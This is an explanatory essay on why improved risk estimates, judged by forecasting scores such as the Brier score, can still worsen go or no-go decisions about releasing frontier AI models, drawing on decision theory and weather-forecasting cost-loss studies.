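# Why better risk estimates can still produce worse decisions about releasing AI models

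## How an estimate becomes a decision, and when better information cannot hurt

A company that has trained a new artificial intelligence (AI) model has to decide whether to release it, which is called the go or no-go decision. For most models, the decision depends on quality, price and timing. For the most capable ones, it also depends on danger, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-protected computer systems. The company tests the model, estimates how likely it is to enable serious harm, and compares the estimate with a limit it set in advance. If the estimate is below the limit, the company releases the model. If not, it holds the model back, either permanently or until it has added safeguards.

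Better risk estimates often lead to better decisions, but an estimate can improve by the usual measures of forecasting while the decisions based on it get worse. This can happen because a go or no-go decision depends only on whether the estimate falls above or below a threshold, while the usual measures also depend on other properties of the estimate.

AI developers set their thresholds in published scaling policies, which link a model's dangerous capabilities to safeguards or limits on release. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. Twelve companies had such a policy by December 2025, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, and a slightly different nine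 set conditions for halting a planned release.

OpenAI's policy shows how such a line works. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in its upcoming Astra model and was pausing work on it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. After more testing, the company concluded on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that the model did meet the Critical threshold because, with the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By 4 September OpenAI had released Astra, according to Fadilpašić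 (2026) in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

The estimate of what the model could do went up, yet the decision went from pause to release. The threshold required stronger safeguards rather than a ban, and OpenAI judged that it had them. The decision therefore depended on the threshold's requirements and OpenAI's judgment of its safeguards as well as on the estimate.

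A capability threshold is also a stand-in for what a developer ultimately cares about, which is harm. A risk threshold sets a limit on the probability and severity of harm, but few policies have a usable one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Anthropic weighs risks against benefits more openly under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In February, the company dropped its promise to keep its own risks acceptable whatever competitors did. It publishes reports on whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks.

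The arithmetic below uses an explicit limit on the tolerable chance of harm, which developers mostly leave unstated. It still fairly describes what they do, because anyone who releases one model and holds back another on grounds of risk is acting as if only the first fell below such a limit.

### Where the line belongs

The decision is whether to release a model or hold it back. Holding it back causes a loss C, which covers the delay, the benefits that users go without and the work of building safeguards. Releasing it causes no loss unless serious harm follows, in which case the loss is L. We assume for now that holding it back prevents all of L.

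If the probability of harm is p, releasing the model costs p × L on average. Holding it back costs C, whatever would have happened. So precaution pays when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

The fraction C/L is the cost ratio, and it sets the decision threshold. To minimise its expected loss, the developer should hold the model back when the probability of harm is at or above this threshold. At exactly the threshold, both options have the same expected loss, and holding back is a convention. If precaution has a cost of 5 and harm a loss of 100, in the same units, the threshold is 5%.

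L stands for the loss that precaution *prevents*, which may be less than the whole harm. If the safeguards would stop only half of the harmful cases, precaution saves 50 on average where harm would have followed, and the threshold rises to 10%. More severe harm lowers the threshold. If precaution would prevent a loss ten thousand times its cost, the threshold drops to 0.01%, a probability so small that hardly anyone can estimate it directly.

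The two possible mistakes differ in avoidable loss. Holding back a model that would have done no harm wastes C. Releasing one that does harm loses L when holding it back would have lost only C, so the avoidable loss is L − C. With the figures above, the avoidable loss is 5 for a needless precaution and 95 for a harmful release, a ratio of 1 to 19. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) uses the same accounting in general form, scaling the losses to τ for a false alarm and 1 − τ for a miss, where τ is the threshold.

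The decision loss is the average loss to the developer and everyone else, over many cases, when the developer uses an estimate with a given threshold to make decisions. Medical researchers use a closely related measure called net benefit.

### How forecasters grade an estimate

Forecasting has its own measures of quality, and they are older and better known than decision loss.

A forecaster is calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the models that a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% risk of harm, about 10% turn out to be harmful. Calibration is attractive because it lets other people take the numbers at face value. In an example from Rossellini and colleagues, an airline deciding whether to cancel flights wants severe weather to occur about 80% of the time when the forecast gives it an 80% chance.

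Calibration has a well-known weakness, which *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) illustrates with a toy case. The event has a 90% chance of happening in half of the cases and a 10% chance in the other half. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens half the time, but the forecast is useless to anyone who needs to tell the cases apart. It lacks informativeness, which is how well an estimate separates dangerous cases from safe ones, whatever numbers it attaches to them. A forecaster who labelled the two groups "blue" and "green" would be more informative.

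Forecasters use proper scoring rules to grade both properties at once. A rule is proper if forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. The most familiar is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes that a model has a 10% chance of causing harm, reporting 10% gives an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², which is 0.09. Reporting 25%, perhaps to be on the safe side, raises the expected score to 0.1125, and reporting less than 10% would raise it too.

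Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show how the Brier score splits into three parts: miscalibration, information loss, and noise that nobody could remove with the evidence available. Information loss arises when a forecaster gives the same number to cases whose risks differ. The noise remains because even a model with a known 10% risk will either cause harm or not. Recalibration, which adjusts stated probabilities to match observed frequencies, can reduce miscalibration but cannot recover distinctions the forecaster never made. If a forecaster gave every case a 50% risk, for example, recalibration could not identify which cases had a 90% risk.

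### Three forecasters and a thousand models

The measures give different results in a simple hypothetical example. It assumes a thousand models, more than any developer releases, because round numbers make the sums easy to check.

Suppose that of 1,000 models, 900 carry a 1% risk of serious harm and 100 carry a 10% risk. Holding back a model loses 5 units of value and prevents a harm that would mean a loss of 100, so the threshold for holding one back is a 5% risk. The developer cannot see the true risks. It takes a forecaster's estimates at face value and holds back every model estimated at 5% or above.

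Forecaster A is an alarmist who overestimates the risk for both groups, giving 4% for the 900 safer models and 25% for the 100 riskier ones. But 4% is below the threshold and 25% is above it, so the developer releases the 900 and holds back the 100. The released models cause 9 harms on average, at a cost of 900, and precaution for the other 100 costs 500. The total is 1,400, and knowing the true risks would not lower it.

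Forecaster B looks at the overall record. Across all 1,000 models, the expected number of harms is 9 + 10 = 19, so B estimates a 1.9% risk of harm for every model. B is perfectly calibrated. The developer releases every model, which leads to 19 harms on average and an expected loss of 1,900.

Forecaster C knows the field well but plays down the worst cases. C correctly estimates the risk at 1% for the safer models but underestimates it at 4% for the riskier ones. Both estimates are below 5%, so the developer again releases everything and loses 1,900.

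The Brier scores rank the three differently. Every forecaster's score includes the same irreducible noise, about 0.0179 here. Subtracting it leaves the excess Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the true risk. For A, this is 0.9 × 0.03² + 0.1 × 0.15², or 0.00306. The same calculation gives 0.00073 for B and 0.00036 for C.

| Forecaster | Says of the 900 (true risk 1%) | Says of the 100 (true risk 10%) | Developer holds back | Total cost | Excess Brier score |
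|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 25% | the riskier 100 | 1,400 | 0.00306 |
| B | 1.9% | 1.9% | none | 1,900 | 0.00073 |
| C | 1% | 4% | none | 1,900 | 0.00036 |

The forecaster with the worst score leads to the best decisions. A developer that replaced A with C would cut the excess score by almost 90% but end up 500 worse off.

B and C reach the same bad result for different reasons. B has lost information, because it gives the riskier models the same number as the others, and recalibration has nothing to correct. C still sorts the models into the same two groups as A, and anyone who checked its record would find that about 10 in 100 of the "4%" models did harm. Reading C's 4% as 10% would bring the cost down to 1,400, and so would keeping C's numbers and holding back every model at, say, 3% or above. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that if a recalibration keeps the forecasts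 in the same order, some shift of the threshold on the original numbers would produce the same decisions. So when a developer using C decides badly, whether to blame the estimate or the threshold is partly a matter of taste.

A was lucky in the sense that its errors happened to leave both estimates on the correct side of 5%. At a different threshold, the same errors could have led to a wrong decision. If precaution cost 2 per model instead of 5, the threshold would fall to 2%. A developer using A's estimates would then take precautions with every model, because A puts the risk of even the safer ones at 4%, and this would cost 2,000. With B's estimates, the developer would still release everything, at a cost of 1,900. With C's estimate of 4% for the 100 riskier models, the developer would now hold those back for 200 and accept 900 in harm from the rest, for a total of 1,100. At this threshold,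 the costs rank in the same order as the Brier scores.

The forecasts were the same in both calculations, and only the loss from taking precautions changed. The Brier score does not reflect that change because it in effect averages the decision loss over every possible threshold, while a developer uses the one threshold that follows from its own losses. The score also does not show luck like A's, which is a reason to check decisions separately but not to trust alarmists.

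When an error puts an estimate on the wrong side of the threshold, the loss is the distance between the true risk and the threshold, multiplied by L. For C's riskier models that is (10% − 5%) × 100, or 5 per model. If the true risk had been 5.1%, the same mistake would have lost only 0.1. But a small numerical error can do great damage if the forecast is near the threshold and the truth is far from it. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, imagine a weather forecaster who says 50.01% on half of all days and 49.99% on the other half. It never rains on the 50.01% days and always rains on the 49.99% days. Overall it rains half the time, so the forecasts are within 0.01 percentage points of a perfectly calibrated 50%. But a person who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 50% carries it on every dry day and never has it when it rains.

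Some measures of calibration do guarantee a limit on losses. The expected calibration error is the average gap between a stated probability and how often the event happens when that probability is given. Rossellini and colleagues prove that it caps what a decider can lose by taking forecasts at face value instead of translating them in the best possible way. For forecaster C the average gap is 0.6 percentage points, because a tenth of the models have a gap of 6 points and the rest have none. The cap is therefore 0.6 units per model, or 600 in all, and the actual loss from misreading C is 500. For B the gap and the loss from misreading are both zero, but B's forecasts are of little use however one reads them. Low calibration error therefore protects against one kind of bad decision. A has the largest average gap, 4.2 points, yet taking its forecasts at face value loses nothing, so high calibration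 error does not prove that any decision was bad.

### What Good and Blackwell proved

None of this contradicts the intuition that information is worth having. Two mid-twentieth-century results make that intuition precise. One concerns whether to look at free evidence, and the other concerns which of two sources to prefer.

A single decision maker who uses free information optimally cannot expect to lose by it. This result is named after the British statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

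The proof relies on the fact that someone who has looked at the evidence can still do whatever they would have done without looking. They can also choose the best act separately for each finding, which is at least as good, on average, as choosing one act for all of them. In the example, a developer that knows only the overall 1.9% risk releases every model, for an average loss of 1.9. With a free and reliable test, the developer could sort the models into the two groups. Nine times in ten the test indicates a 1% risk, and the developer releases the model, for an average loss of 1. One time in ten it indicates a 10% risk, and the developer takes the precaution, for a loss of 5. The average loss is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, which is 0.5 less per model than without the test. If the test could only move the estimate between 1% and 4%, it would never change a decision, so its value would be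 zero, the lowest value it can have.

In Good's result, "expect" refers to the average over everything the test might show, judged before anyone has seen it. Individual precautions can still look wasteful in hindsight, because about 90 of the 100 models that the developer holds back after the test would have done no harm.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* sets out the proof's assumptions. The agent maximises expected utility and revises its beliefs by the rules of conditional probability. The observation is free, meaning that it takes no money or time and causes no missed opportunities. Making the observation also must not affect any event on which the decision's success depends, though it may change what the agent believes about those events.

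They also argue that the theorem can fail in unexpected cases. Suppose a clock face has sixty unmarked positions and one hand, and a quick glance places the hand only to within one position either way. Before looking, a gambler can buy a bet on "odd" or a bet on "even", each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar. At even chances, neither is worth buying. If the hand is at 52, the glance leaves 51, 52 and 53 as candidates. Two of the three are odd, so the gambler buys "odd" and loses. The same happens wherever the hand is. The example depends on the gambler being unable to tell exactly which evidence the glance supplied, since anyone who knew that the candidates were 51, 52 and 53 could work out that the hand must be in the middle. Philosophers dispute whether evidence behaves this way, and the example is a weak reason for an AI developer to skip a test.

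Another exception is harder to dismiss. Good's theorem assumes an agent with exact probabilities, and Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that it does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision rules philosophers have proposed for them. A company that "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability probably has something like a range of probabilities, so the optimal use of new evidence depends on a prior choice about how to act on a range.

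David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) builds on a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. One source of evidence is more informative than another if, in *every* decision problem, a decider can use it to attain any level of risk attainable with the other. So a developer with a 1% threshold, a developer with a 30% threshold and someone facing an entirely different choice must all be able to do at least as well with the more informative source.

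This condition has an equivalent that is much easier to check. The better source is one from which a person could produce the worse one by discarding information or adding random noise, as QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states more formally. Anyone with A's forecasts can produce B's by replacing both numbers with 1.9%, but nobody can recover A's forecasts from B's. Blackwell proved one direction of this equivalence in 1951, along with the converse for problems with two possible states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) completed the proof and added that with two states the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error. For release decisions, the states are "harmful" and "harmless", and the errors are misses and false alarms.

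In the example, holding back the models that A rates highest stops 10 of the 19 expected harms, or 53%. It also holds back 90 of the 981 harmless models, a false alarm rate of about 9%. A developer with only B's forecasts could reach the same false alarm rate by holding back models at random, but would stop only about 9% of the harms.

A and C are equally informative under Blackwell's definition because they sort the models identically. They are worth the same to a decider who knows how to interpret each of them, and both are worth more than B. C led to an extra loss of 500 because the developer took its 4% estimate at face value. Good's idealised agent would have checked C's record first and treated the 4% as a warning.

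Blackwell's ordering also leaves many pairs of sources unranked. One test might be excellent at clearing harmless models but mediocre at spotting the worst ones, while another has the opposite strengths. Then neither is more informative, and which one a developer should prefer depends on its threshold. A scoring rule will still rank them, because it gives each a single number. If one calibrated forecaster is more informative than another, its Brier score will be at least as good, but a better Brier score doesn't imply that a forecaster is more informative. People make this mistaken inference when they replace an old estimate with a better-scoring one and expect better decisions.

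### The conditions

Together, the two results imply that better information cannot hurt a decision maker, but only when several conditions hold. Changing the thousand-model example one thing at a time shows what can go wrong when each condition fails.

1. The new estimate must be more informative, and not merely better scored. Replacing A with B improves the Brier score and makes the calibration perfect, and it costs 500 because the riskier models vanish into the average. Replacing A with C leaves the information as it was and costs 500 too, unless the developer learns to read the new numbers.

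2. The threshold must match the costs. Suppose the developer uses 12% when its costs call for 5%, perhaps because it chose the line years ago while working with A's inflated forecasts. With A, the mistake does no damage: 25% is still above the line, 4% is still below it, and the total stays at 1,400. Then a perfect forecaster arrives, who says 1% and 10%. Both numbers are now under 12%. The developer releases everything and pays 1,900. The old exaggeration and the old threshold had been cancelling out, and correcting only one of them made matters worse.

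3. The estimate must concern the outcome that the choice changes. Imagine that 7 of the 10 expected harms from the riskier models would happen even if the developer held those models back, because attackers could use a rival's model instead. The forecast of 10% is still accurate for what follows a release. But the marginal risk, meaning the risk that the release adds to what would exist without it, is only 3%. Holding the 100 models back costs 500 and leaves 700 of harm in place, or 1,200 together. Releasing them costs 1,000. A developer that compares the accurate 10% with its 5% threshold chooses the more expensive option.

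4. The decider must follow the estimate. Say a release committee overrules half of A's warnings, choosing no better than a coin would. It holds back 50 of the riskier models for 250 and lets the other 50 go, with 500 in expected harm. Adding the 900 from the safer models brings the total to 1,650, so half of the forecast's value is gone. This condition is less strict than it sounds. A committee that overrules the forecast because it knows something the forecaster does not might beat 1,400. Whether real deciders have that kind of knowledge, or only believe they do, is something that has to come from data.

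5. Nobody else may react to the estimate. Good's proof has one decision maker, and the facts stay put while that person looks. A published risk estimate has readers. Suppose the developer announces, correctly, that 900 of its models are low-risk, and customers respond by dropping precautions of their own, so that the risk from those models doubles to 2%. The developer's decisions are still right given the new risks: it holds back the 100 and releases the 900. The total is now 500 + 1,800 = 2,300, compared with 1,900 when nobody could tell the models apart. It does not take a doubling, either. A rise from 1% to about 1.6% is enough to wipe out everything the information gained.

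## Weather forecasts: higher accuracy, lower value to the user

Meteorologists have long studied the gap between accurate forecasts and useful ones. A fruit grower, an airline and a road-gritting crew can sensibly respond to the same 10% chance of frost in different ways. Allan Murphy, the meteorologist behind much of this work, therefore distinguished a forecast's quality from its value. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, summarises quality as how closely the forecast matches what happened, and value as how much it helps someone make a better decision.

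The usual way to measure a forecast's value is the cost-loss model, which applies the arithmetic behind the threshold C/L to the weather. Here C is what a user pays for protection against bad weather, and L is what an unprotected user loses when bad weather comes. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to the early twentieth century.

Airlines face this kind of choice when they load fuel. Doswell and Brooks's *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services* describes a 1995 study of one airline at one airport. Carrying extra fuel wastes money if the weather at the destination stays clear, but a plane without it has to divert if the weather turns bad.

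### Value as a share of the possible saving

Putting a number on value requires a baseline. The model uses climatology, meaning the long-run frequency of the event, or base rate. A user who knows only the base rate will either always protect or never protect, whichever is cheaper. Their average expense is the smaller of C and base rate × L. A user with perfect forecasts would protect only when the event was coming, and would pay base rate × C on average. The value of a real forecast is the share of that possible saving that it achieves:

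V = (expense with climatology − expense with the forecast) / (expense with climatology − expense with perfect forecasts)

A perfect forecast has a value of 1. A forecast with a value of 0 is no better than knowing the base rate. If the value is negative, the user would do better to ignore the forecast.

The same forecast can be worth a lot to one user and nothing to another, depending on the user's cost ratio (the cost of protecting against an event divided by the loss that protection prevents). Richardson examined five-day-ahead yes-or-no forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in a day across the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. Users with a cost ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while those with ratios above 0.6 or below 0.2 got none. Value is highest for users whose cost ratio equals the base rate. Always protecting and never protecting cost them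 the same on average, so the base rate doesn't help them choose and a forecast can add the most.

### Fewer mistakes, higher costs

A more accurate forecast can be less valuable to its user. In a hypothetical example, a fruit grower has 100 frosts over 1,000 nights. The grower's old forecast warns of frost on 190 nights, catching 90 frosts and giving 100 false alarms. A new forecast warns on 80 nights, catching 60 frosts and giving 20 false alarms. The old forecast is wrong on 110 nights and the new one on 60. If "frost" counts as a forecast of 100% and "no frost" as 0%, the Brier score is the share of nights on which the forecast is wrong, so it improves from 0.11 to 0.06.

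Protecting the trees costs the grower 5 a night, and a frost on unprotected trees destroys 100 worth of fruit. A second user faces the same loss but pays 50 for protection.

| | Grower (cost ratio 5%) | Second user (cost ratio 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expense with climatology | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Expense with the old forecast | 1,950 | 10,500 |
| Expense with the new forecast | 4,400 | 8,000 |
| Expense with perfect forecasts | 500 | 5,000 |
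| Value of the old forecast | 68% | −10% |
| Value of the new forecast | 13% | 40% |

The new forecast makes about half as many mistakes but more than doubles the grower's expense. Having 80 fewer false alarms saves the grower 400, but the 30 additional missed frosts cost a net 2,850. False alarms cost the second user enough that the same change in errors saves that user money overall.

According to Doswell and Brooks, Murphy and Ehrendorfer found in 1987 that an accuracy score determines a forecast's value only under several simplifying assumptions. Without those assumptions, forecasts with the same score can differ in value, and a forecast can be worth less to a user than another with a slightly worse score. This is possible because no single number describes all of a forecast's errors. Even a yes-or-no forecast can either miss an event or give a false alarm, and users differ in how much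 weight they give each error.

Doswell and Brooks add two counterexamples. The first is a forecast service that is always wrong, predicting rain before every dry day and sun before every wet one. An intelligent user would prepare for the opposite and do very well. They admit that this example is contrived, but the second is more realistic. An agency that measures accuracy by the share of events it detects can raise that share just by predicting the event more often. A user who suffers from false alarms will then find the forecasts less valuable, even though the agency's measured accuracy has gone up.

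The problem gets worse when there are more than two options. *On the Nature of the Nonexistence of Ordinal Relationships* (1977) examined an orchard with three actions and three states of the weather, and again found that a more accurate forecast could be less valuable to the user. An AI developer that can release, restrict or withhold a model also has three actions.

These results prove that a reversal is possible but don't show that it is common. Doswell and Brooks thought that, under any reasonable measure of accuracy, value was unlikely to rise for most users when accuracy fell.

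### What the Brier score averages

The grower's two forecasts rank as they do on the Brier score because the score measures users' average expense across all possible thresholds. The derivation takes only a few lines.

When L = 1, each user's cost of protection equals their threshold, θ. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and all users receive the same forecast probability p, those with thresholds up to p each pay θ for protection. Averaged over the whole population, those payments come to p²/2. The remaining users, a share of 1 − p, do nothing.

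- If the event does not happen, the users who did nothing pay nothing. The average expense is p²/2.
- If the event happens, each of them loses 1. The average expense is p²/2 + (1 − p), which equals (1 − p)²/2 + 1/2.

The Brier score for a single forecast is p² if the event does not happen and (1 − p)² if it does. So over many cases:

average expense = ½ × Brier score + ½ × base rate

The part of the expense that comes from the base rate is the same whichever forecast people use, and would remain even if forecasts were perfect. The forecast with the better Brier score therefore always saves money for this evenly spread population as a whole.

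In the frost example, the average expense falls from 0.105 with the old forecast to 0.08 with the new one. But the new forecast is better only for users whose threshold is above about 27%. Their gains exceed the combined losses of everyone below that, including the grower, whose threshold is 5%.

The statistician Mark Schervish generalised this in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). Every proper scoring rule, subject to mild technical conditions, is a weighted average of decision losses at different thresholds. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, write it as

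S(p, y) = ∫ loss(θ; p, y) dH(θ)

where y is the outcome and H sets the weight on each threshold. The loss is θ for a false alarm, 1 − θ for a miss and zero for a correct decision. Even weights give the Brier score. Putting all the weight on one threshold gives a score that measures the decision loss of one kind of user and ignores everybody else's. Between these extremes are other familiar rules. The logarithmic score, for example, puts much more weight on thresholds near 0 and 100%, as Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, point out.

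The philosopher Levinstein reads the theorem in the other direction, from decisions to scoring rules. People who do not know which decisions they will face can average over the good and bad decisions that a belief might lead to, and under natural assumptions the result is a proper scoring rule. On this reading, the Brier score suits someone who has no idea what their threshold will be, unlike a company that has already set one.

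### Users with a threshold of 1% or 5%

The Brier score gives thresholds up to 5% a twentieth of the total weight, and those up to 1% a hundredth. The errors that matter at these thresholds also tend to be small in absolute terms, and squaring makes them smaller.

Suppose a forecaster gives 0% to cases whose true risk is 4%. This adds 0.0016 to the Brier score for those cases. A user with a 1% threshold now goes unprotected and, if L is 100, loses 4 per case on average, where protection would have cost 1. A user with a 5% threshold loses nothing, because 0% and 4% are both below that threshold. Another forecaster gives 60% to cases whose true risk is 50%. This adds 0.01, about six times as much, but it affects neither user, because both would protect at either estimate.

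Many real users seem to have low thresholds. The few studies that Richardson found put the cost ratio at 3% for drying raisins, 2% to 5% for orchards, 1% to 12% for loading aircraft fuel and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced an AI weather model, focuses on ratios of roughly 1% to 20% for severe weather because they are more typical in practice.

A forecast with a mediocre score can still be valuable to such users. Richardson gives the example of five-day-ahead forecasts of whether more than 20 mm of rain would fall in a day, which happened about 2% of the time. Their Brier skill score, which measures improvement over climatology, was only 0.06 out of a possible 1. Yet the users who benefited most, all with low cost ratios, got about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts.

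The choice of score can also affect what weather agencies invest in. They produce probabilities from an ensemble, a set of model runs that start from slightly different conditions. If 5 of 50 runs produce a storm, the raw probability is 10%. With 50 runs, the smallest probability above zero is 2%, which is too coarse for someone who would act on a 1% risk. In an idealised study, Richardson found little improvement in the Brier skill score beyond 30 to 50 runs. But for an event with a 1% base rate, he found potential benefits from several hundred runs when he weighted the score towards users with low cost ratios. An agency that judged its ensemble by the Brier score alone might therefore use too few runs for these users.

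### Two weather models and three decisions

*Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (Raeth and Ludwig, December 2025) tested whether the model that scores best on standard measures is also the best for a particular decision. It compared the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) with ArchesWeatherGen, an AI model. Each supplied 50-member ensemble forecasts for 2021, up to 15 days ahead, on a 1.5-degree grid.

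The standard measures included the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score from a yes-or-no event to a range of temperatures or wind speeds. Raeth and Ludwig then simulated users who always chose the action with the lowest expected cost under the forecast. They recorded the costs those users incurred and the "cost gap", which is the difference between expected and incurred cost.

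The first decision was whether to protect crops from frost. The two models had similar standard scores for temperature, with the AI model slightly worse at 7 and 10 days. But the AI model had the smaller cost gap for plants that die only at very low temperatures, an advantage that shrank or reversed for plants that die at milder temperatures. Changing the relative cost of missed and needless protection had a similar effect, and actual costs generally followed the same pattern. So two farmers with slightly different crops could have good reasons to choose different models.

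The second decision was whether to protect people from extreme heat, and the standard scores were again similar. The AI model's cost gap was often smaller at high temperatures, and the model did better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe. The third decision was how much electricity an offshore wind farm should promise to deliver, with a choice of ten output levels and an option to switch the turbines off. For forecasts one day ahead, which matter most for electricity trading, the AI model scored slightly worse on the standard measure for wind speed but led to slightly lower costs.

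This is better evidence than an invented example because the forecasts and the weather were real, though the decisions were hypothetical. Raeth and Ludwig found no existing cost functions for these tasks, so they wrote their own, and they did not observe any farmers or wind farm operators. They also checked each model against a different reconstruction of the 2021 weather, which may account for some of the differences. The study supports the claim that the best model depends on the decision, but it is weaker evidence of how much money a user would lose by choosing the wrong model.

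### When people stop responding to warnings

All of these users act whenever the forecast reaches their threshold, but real people tire of false alarms. Roulston and Smith added this effect to the cost-loss model in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (2004), starting with Aesop's fable. They estimate that responding to a warning would cost six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 in total, and that a wolf would take three sheep worth $600 in total. The cost ratio is 10%, so the boy should cry wolf when the chance of a wolf reaches 10%, even though up to 90% of his warnings could then be false. In the fable, the villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

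In the model, a forecaster issues a warning when the probability reaches a chosen level, and a share q of people comply. If q is fixed, the best warning threshold is still C/L, however low q is. The result changes if people comply less when more warnings are false. A lower threshold then covers more of the dangerous days but reduces compliance with every warning, including those for the most dangerous days.

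Roulston and Smith first assume that forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that compliance equals the warning threshold, so that a 40% threshold gets 40% compliance. If protection costs almost nothing, the loss that warnings prevent is proportional to

t × (1 − t²)/2

where t is the threshold. The first factor is compliance and the second is the harm on the days with warnings. The product is largest when t = 1/√3, or about 58%, although C/L is close to zero.

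Milder intolerance also has a large effect. In another version, with a cost ratio of 1%, compliance is about 40% if the forecaster warns at 1% and about 79% if the forecaster waits until 30%. The best threshold is about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cuts the average expense by more than half. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated throughout, and the 1% threshold does worse because fewer people comply with the warnings.

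The UK's severe weather warning service used a 60% threshold for its early warnings at the time, which looks far too high for events with low cost ratios. Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance could justify it, but their own results make this a weak defence. When high probabilities are rare, as they are for extreme weather, a 60% threshold is best only if people are very intolerant of false alarms, and even then raising the threshold that high cuts expenses by less than 5%. The compliance curve is also an assumption. Roulston and Smith call the real relationship poorly understood, so the model is a reason to measure how people respond, but not to adopt any particular threshold.

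*What is the true value of forecasts?* models people whose use of a forecast depends on their recent experience with it instead of on statistics. They get less value from it than the standard model predicts, especially when their cost ratio and the forecast's skill are both intermediate.

An agency can also adjust the estimate instead of the threshold. Loveday and colleagues describe how Australia's Bureau of Meteorology did this for thunderstorms. Over most of the tropics in summer, whenever the chance of rain exceeded 34%, forecasters raised the forecast chance of a thunderstorm to at least 30%, which made a thunderstorm icon appear in public forecasts. That may help people who look only at the icon. But someone who reads the number and acts at 25% could take precautions on days when the original estimate was 15%.

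### Forecasts that are better at every threshold

These reversals can't happen when one forecast leads to a lower loss than another at *every* threshold. Statisticians call this dominance. The dominant forecast is better for every user in the cost-loss model, so choosing it doesn't require knowing anyone's costs. It also does better on every proper score, since each proper score is a weighted average of those losses. Ehm and colleagues propose checking for dominance with a Murphy diagram, which plots each forecast's average loss against the threshold; if the curves never cross, one forecast dominates.

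If both forecasters use their evidence perfectly, the forecast that is more informative in Blackwell's sense dominates the other. Real forecasters rarely meet that standard, and *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) calls dominance a "rare situation". In 1988, Ehrendorfer and Murphy found that comparing the accuracy of two forecasting systems generally does not show whether one is more informative than the other, unless the system in question exceeds a fairly high critical level of accuracy.

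Five published comparisons had mixed results. In two of them, an ensemble was better than a single forecast at every threshold. Richardson found that, for forecasts of rain five days ahead, all users gained more from the ECMWF ensemble than from a single forecast. ECMWF reports the same result for its ensemble against its high-resolution single forecast.

In the other three studies, which forecast ranked higher depended on the user. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* found that a 24-hour ensemble was worth more to most users, but not to those with cost ratios between 20% and 50%. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), an AI ensemble helped a wider range of users than a single forecast did one day ahead. For unusually warm temperatures, the ensemble had value at cost ratios from 1% to 71%, compared with 6% to 56% for the single forecast. From seven days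 ahead, however, the single forecast still had a small value at cost ratios above about 30%, while the ensemble's value shifted towards users with lower ratios. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) compared two solar flare forecasts, and which one scored better depended on how the scoring rule weighted the thresholds.

Two cases out of five are too few to give a general rate, and four of the five compare an ensemble with a single forecast, which gives the ensemble an obvious advantage. Still, the exceptions in the weather comparisons all occurred at fairly high thresholds. A user with a 5% threshold had no reason to prefer the single forecast in any of the four. The ensembles gave that user information about unlikely events that a single forecast leaves out, whereas the grower's new forecast reduced false alarms by missing more frosts.

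## Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics: when the score barely registers the error that matters

A frost forecaster finds out the next morning whether a forecast was right, and after a few winters has hundreds of results to learn from. No such record exists for epidemics that AI helps to cause. Developers still need to estimate the risk, because help with biological weapons is one of the main dangers that might lead them to hold a model back.

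The largest survey of expert opinion on the subject is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. It asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

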